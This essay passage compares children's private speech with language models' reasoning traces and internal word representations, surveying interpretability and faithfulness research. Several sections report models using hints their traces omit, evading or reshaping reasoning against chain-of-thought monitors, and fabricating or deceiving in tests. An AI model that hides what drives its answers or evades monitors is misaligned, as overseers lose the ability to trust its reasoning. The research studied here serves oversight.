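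Vygotsky's explanation fits the odd wording better than the shortening. He thought speech for oneself becomes hard for others to follow because nobody else needs to follow it. Likewise, when models mixed languages or produced nonsensical tokens, nothing in their training had rewarded clear reasoning steps. But this made traces odd more than it made them short. Traces that lost words did so mainly because of a penalty, a format or a schedule of deletions that engineers had chosen. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* overlooks this difference when it likens its robot's compact lists of numbers to mature inner speech. The robot's designers fixed that format, and the robot never had a longer form of its own to shorten.

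### Harder problems and short forms that fail

In Fernyhough's model, people return to fuller inner speech when a problem is hard. Reasoning models also write more on harder problems. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found this for models with and without reasoning training, measuring difficulty by how often models got a problem wrong.

Models also tend to write longer traces on problems that take people longer. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites a comparison on seven kinds of task, including arithmetic, syllogisms and abstract patterns, in which the correlation between trace length and average human response time ranged from 0.34 to 0.89. Some of this correlation could arise because longer questions take people longer to read. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) controlled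 for question length on tasks where people choose the better explanation of some facts, and the correlation for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B remained highly significant. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) used abstract visual puzzles and found weaker rank correlations, from 0.16 to 0.30, for five reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, which had no reasoning training, showed no correlation (−0.05).

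This is evidence that harder problems produce longer traces, but re-expansion changes form as well as length. When a problem is hard, a person's speech to herself goes from a word or two back to sentences, which makes it more like ordinary speech. Reasoning models write in sentences on easy problems too, so a long trace on a hard problem is mostly more of the same. Difficulty can also make traces less like ordinary speech. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* reports that models mixed languages more as questions went from elementary to college level.

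People and models also differ when they fail. In the visual puzzle study, people's unsuccessful attempts were slightly shorter than their successful ones, presumably because they gave up, while the models' unsuccessful attempts were longer. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tried three levels of the reasoning-effort setting on two open models, and the match with human response times stayed the same. They conclude that the match comes from training and doesn't depend on how the model is run. A person expands inner speech again when the situation requires it, as the man who is late does when he stops at the edge of the pond.

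More text is also not always useful. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sorted questions by how often a model could solve them. Length made little difference on the easiest questions, which the model solved anyway, or on the hardest, which it failed anyway. On questions it sometimes solved, accuracy was highest when the reasoning trace was about as long as a typical correct one or slightly shorter. Children in Fernyhough and Fradley's study talked to themselves most on puzzles of medium difficulty, where the talk could presumably help most, whereas the models write most on the hardest problems.

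A closer test of re-expansion is whether a model goes back to words when a short form isn't working. Compressed notes from someone else can make a model do roughly this. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) gave models compressed versions of background text, some unreadable to people. The models could often still use the text, but the more it was compressed, the more reasoning they tended to write. The paper's cautious explanation is that compression had made some of the evidence missing or hard to get at, so the models had to work it out again.

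Xie and colleagues' system switches between short and full forms as it reasons. A small network drafts up to five of the next tokens, and a second component scores how reliable each one is. The system compresses the reliable tokens into one internal state and writes out the rest. On the Carmen problem it would probably compress "Each crossword takes" and write out "10 × 3 = 30". Without the scoring step, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM-Hard fell from 29.7% to 1.7%. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and fewer written tokens, the system made shorter, more cautious compressions. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) describes a similar method, SwiReasoning, which switches between latent and written reasoning according to how uncertain the model is.

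These systems come closest to re-expansion, since they use words when the short form looks risky. With Qwen3-4B, the system also kept more of its text on harder problems, writing 54% of the full length on GSM-Hard and 38% on the easy set MultiArith. But GSM-Hard is hard mainly because its numbers are large, and the system has learned to write out the many tokens they take up. The extra text may therefore reflect the number of digits more than the difficulty of the reasoning.

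The multiplication model can't go back to writing out its steps when a problem is hard. Deng and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small couldn't learn to multiply eleven-digit numbers with all its steps removed. Stopping the removal partway gave an accuracy above 70% at four times the speed of full written reasoning. But the model then writes the same share of the steps for every problem, including those it could have solved without them, whereas a person who can multiply in her head writes out steps only for the problems she can't do mentally.

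## Does the written reasoning guide what the model does?

Vygotsky and Piaget disagreed about whether a child's talk to herself guides what she does or only accompanies it. The same question arises for a language model's reasoning trace. In 2023, Fernyhough and Borghi thought it was still uncertain whether inner speech in artificial agents in general has "a genuinely causal role" in improving their performance.

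Researchers were able to check whether inner speech guided behavior in a simulated agent. The agent took a card-sorting test that measures how well people switch between rules, and disabling parts of the system showed that inner speech made it more flexible. A language model has no separate inner-speech component to disable, because the same parameters produce the written reasoning and the answer, so researchers interfere with the written reasoning instead.

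### Interfering with the trace

A model might be asked how long Carmen spends on puzzles in total if she spends 30 minutes on crosswords and 40 on sudokus. A researcher can cut the trace off after the crosswords and make the model answer at once. If it still answers 70, it didn't need the rest of the text. The researcher can also change the 30 in the trace to 50 and let the model continue. If it then answers 90, it used the number in the trace. Or the researcher can leave the trace unedited and add to the question that a teacher thinks the answer is 90. If the model then answers 90 without mentioning the teacher, its trace has left out what changed its answer.

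When researchers insert an error into a model's written reasoning, a changed answer is easier to interpret than an unchanged one. If they change a number to 50 and the model still answers 70, it may have ignored the reasoning, or it may have used it by noticing the mistake.

Researchers at Anthropic cut short or altered a model's written reasoning to see whether its answers changed (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2023). The model relied heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. Larger models relied on it less in most tasks, presumably because they could solve more problems without it.

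Newer models often use a hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) looked at cases where a hint had changed a model's answer, and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of them and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

In the remaining cases, the hint may have produced both the answer and the argument for it. Vygotsky's boy with the broken pencil raised the same difficulty. But omitting a hint doesn't prove that the trace had no effect on the answer. Vygotsky required speech to direct an action, which it can do without recording every influence on the speaker. A trace could leave out the hint and still contain arithmetic that the model needed.

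A reasoning trace can be a rationalization of an answer the model would have given anyway, or it can be the computation that produces the answer. Emmons and colleagues (2025) distinguished these cases in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. When they made a hint usable only through a calculation too long to do without writing, the traces showed the models using the hint.

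OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* also provides evidence that written reasoning guides what a model does, but only indirectly, because it measures what a reader can learn from the reasoning trace. It defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict something about a model's behavior, such as whether it is deceiving someone. Models that thought for longer tended to be easier to monitor. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at its current scale did not meaningfully reduce monitorability overall, but on some tasks that needed little reasoning, the traces got shorter during training and monitorability fell.

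The results on latent reasoning fit this division, since models could solve Alex's logic puzzle without intermediate steps but needed written ones to multiply very long numbers. So a trace can guide the model when the task is too long to do internally, but on an easy task it may only accompany an answer the model has already reached.

### Words a model has ready but doesn't write

If a model still answers correctly after a researcher cuts short its written reasoning, it must have done the remaining work internally. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for a part of that internal work that the model could put into words. They mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5.

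A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates an internal state. Gurnee and colleagues estimated how a small change in that state would affect what the model went on to say:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the state at layer $\ell$ for token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the state in the last layer for the same or a later token. The researchers averaged over positions and a thousand sample texts to find what a state generally disposes the model to say, not just its effect in one passage. Multiplying a state by $J_\ell$ and putting the result through the model's usual final step gives a ranked list of words. They call this tool the Jacobian lens, and the part of the state it picks out the J-space. The J-space typically holds about 25 active word patterns at a time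 and never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in the state.

One prompt reads, "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers 8 without writing "spider", but "spider" is among the words the lens finds in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" and changed nothing else, the model answered 6. On 50 prompts like this, the swap produced the answer that fit the swapped-in word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

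The pattern for "spider" might contain some of the pattern for "8". To rule this out, the researchers also swapped the patterns for the answers. Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers, so the model seems to work out the animal before the number.

They then built a representation of each unspoken word by a different method and split it into a J-space part and the rest. Exchanging the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Exchanging the rest changed it in 28%, although the rest made up most of the representation, and in 6% when the researchers also held the J-space fixed.

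The model could also do a calculation silently while writing something else. The researchers told it to work out 3² − 2 as it copied a sentence about a painting. When the model was midway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", but the copied sentence contained no sign of the calculation.

Much of what the model does bypasses these words. In one experiment the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French":

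| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |

All four tasks require the model to detect that the passage is in Spanish, but only the first three depended on the unspoken word "Spanish". Similarly, the girl who has practiced tying her shoes no longer needs the rhyme. The parallel is loose, since nothing indicates that the model ever needed the word "Spanish" to write Spanish.

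Gurnee and colleagues also removed the strongest J-space patterns at every token, except those for words the model was about to output. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text and find answers in a passage. With the heaviest removal, it failed almost every question that needed an unspoken intermediate step. On school mathematics problems, it did much worse when it had to answer directly than when it could write out its steps.

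The researchers conclude that the written steps held what the model would otherwise have had to keep in the J-space. Adults likewise relied less on inner speech when an instruction was on the screen. The written steps may also have helped by making the answer longer, which would give a damaged model more chances to recover from a mistake.

### From being asked to acting unasked

One test from the same research concerns self-control, which was central to Vygotsky's idea of what inner speech does. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory that inspired the research, describe it in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The model read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and was asked either to name the country or to name a different one. When the researchers removed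 the pattern for "France" from the earlier of the layers where the J-space is active, the model could still name France when asked for the country. But when asked for a different country, it wrongly named France about five times as often as before. The silent word apparently helped the model hold back an answer it would otherwise have given automatically.

Gurnee and colleagues also tried to change what a model does by changing what it would say if someone asked. They trained Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles when a user interrupted it and told it to reflect, but didn't train it on how to behave when nobody interrupted. They tested it on tasks that could lead it to fabricate something, scoring each answer from 0 for admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting it as real. The training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07, and removing the patterns for 176 words such as "honestly"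 and "truth" raised it back to 0.22. On role-play tasks with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, the training lowered a similar score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the patterns for such words raised it to 0.23.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to Vygotsky's sequence, in which a child says something to another person and later uses it to direct herself. Learning to state the principles when asked affected how the model behaved when nobody asked, and in the fabrication test nearly all of the effect depended on the silent words. But the researchers chose the principles, and no partner reacted to what the model did during training. The model also never went through a stage of saying the principles to itself before following them silently.

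### How near this comes to silent speech

In some respects the J-space resembles inner speech more closely than the trace does. It is silent and holds a few words rather than sentences, and the model can report its contents when asked. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) distinguishes it from a written chain of thought and compares it to the way some people think in words without saying them. The J-space also tends to hold what a task requires. When the model was only deciding where to break a line of text, it had to keep track of the line's length, but the lens showed no number words until the researchers asked for the length.

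The J-space has a different history from inner speech, however. Gurnee and colleagues found it in a base model that had not yet been trained to reason in writing. In Vygotsky's account, a child speaks aloud to herself before she does so silently, but the model had silent words before it produced written reasoning. These words may have developed as the model learned to predict text, but nobody has shown that they are a shortened form of anything the model used to write out.

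It is also hard to tell how verbal this content is, because the lens can only return tokens from the model's vocabulary. When a prompt asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens returned "big" in English as well as the Chinese answer, and changing the English words changed the Chinese reply. The pattern for "big" may therefore represent an idea rather than an English word. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that words have a special role because a language model can only produce tokens. They predict that a model able to generate images could develop a visual counterpart, whereas people can already think in pictures as well as words.

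The lens also returns a list of words, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", without showing how the model relates them. Vygotsky thought inner speech had a grammar of its own, and Fernyhough thinks it sets perspectives against one another, but a list of words can't show either. Butlin and colleagues, in the same set of commentaries, accept that these words have a special role but doubt that they form a single connected stream yet. They point out that the lens selects patterns that strongly influence what the model says, which could partly explain why the patterns influence so much else.

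The words a model represents internally without writing them are short-lived because the model has a fixed number of layers for each token. It can use its internal states from earlier tokens, but to reason for longer than its layers allow, it has to write something down and read it back. Human inner speech includes both passing words and long deliberation, which a language model splits between its internal states and its written reasoning.

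Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic researchers studying Anthropic's models. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies how language models work internally, has replicated some of the findings on a model with public parameters.

### Whom the trace addresses

Vygotsky thought private speech takes its odd form because the speaker is addressing themselves instead of someone else, so it matters whether a reasoning trace has a listener. A program checked DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers, which gave them a kind of audience, but the model's reasoning had none, so the trace was closer to speech for oneself.

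A reasoning trace gains a listener if its contents affect the reward. Some developers use graders, which are language models that read a transcript and score it. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, discusses OpenAI's disclosure that graders had seen the reasoning traces in some of its training. OpenAI called this accidental, so it evidently means to keep traces away from graders. It argued that the mistake had not made the traces less useful for monitoring, and Redwood mostly agreed.

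Schoolwork illustrates the concern. A pupil who knows that her teacher will mark her rough work may write what the teacher wants to see and do her real thinking elsewhere. Her notes become speech for someone else and no longer reliably show how she reached her answer. Writing for a grader is not much like conversation, though, because the grader returns only a score.

A reasoning trace isn't fully private even if it isn't graded during training. The model learned to write from text addressed to readers, and DeepSeek trained R1 to keep its traces readable. Some users also read traces, but only after training, so their reactions don't shape the traces.

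OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports that models have trouble adjusting their reasoning traces. OpenAI finds this reassuring because a model that can't easily reshape its reasoning will find it harder to hide something from a monitor. One would expect a model writing for a reader to be able to adjust its trace to suit that reader, so the difficulty also makes the trace look more like what Piaget called egocentric speech, which doesn't adapt to the hearer.

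Children in Vygotsky's experiments used less private speech when they had no audience, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning traces grew longer without one. A trace apparently doesn't need a listener as long as it helps the model reach the answer, and in that way it depends less on conversation than a small child's private speech does.

### A language model playing a child

In *Private speech: similarities between a large language model and children*, Liang, Tay and Dennis (2026) also use the absence of a listener to test whether a model without reasoning training would talk to itself. They told GPT-4o that it was a child of three or four, alone in a room with building blocks, and let it continue for 20 short responses. Eight sessions produced 509 remarks, such as "Ooo, blocky!". Two researchers sorted these into ten categories that Winsler and others had devised for children, including plans,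 questions and descriptions of the task.

Liang and colleagues compared the share of language-model remarks in each category with the shares in two studies of children. The correlation was 0.93 with a Turkish study of 18 children in free play and 0.01 with an American study of 32 children who built something to match a model. The correlation between the two studies of children was only 0.13. Liang and colleagues conclude that the kind of task matters more than whether the speaker is a child or a language model.

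A correlation over ten categories is weak evidence, because one large category can produce it. Almost half of GPT-4o's remarks described the task or the surroundings, as did many of the Turkish children's. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge what they call the prompt paradox, that a model told to be a child alone with blocks may simply produce what children say in stories. The blocks were imaginary, and the researchers excluded the model's descriptions of its actions before analyzing its speech. The study could show that the remarks were addressed to nobody, but not that they guided anything.

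Liang and colleagues therefore looked for self-talk they hadn't asked for. They asked an older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo-instruct, to recall lists of 100, 200 or 300 items in order, with no instruction about strategy. It sometimes added remarks such as "as best you can", which never appeared with lists of seven. They compare this with children, who talk to themselves more when a task is demanding, and propose studying models as psychologists study children, by recording the incidental remarks a model makes during a task.

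The method could be useful, but a long list may make a model drift from the task into loosely related text. Liang and colleagues didn't test whether the remarks helped. Someone could test this by deleting each remark as it appeared, letting the model continue, and comparing its recall with that of a model that kept its remarks. If the two did equally well, the remarks only accompanied the task and didn't improve recall.
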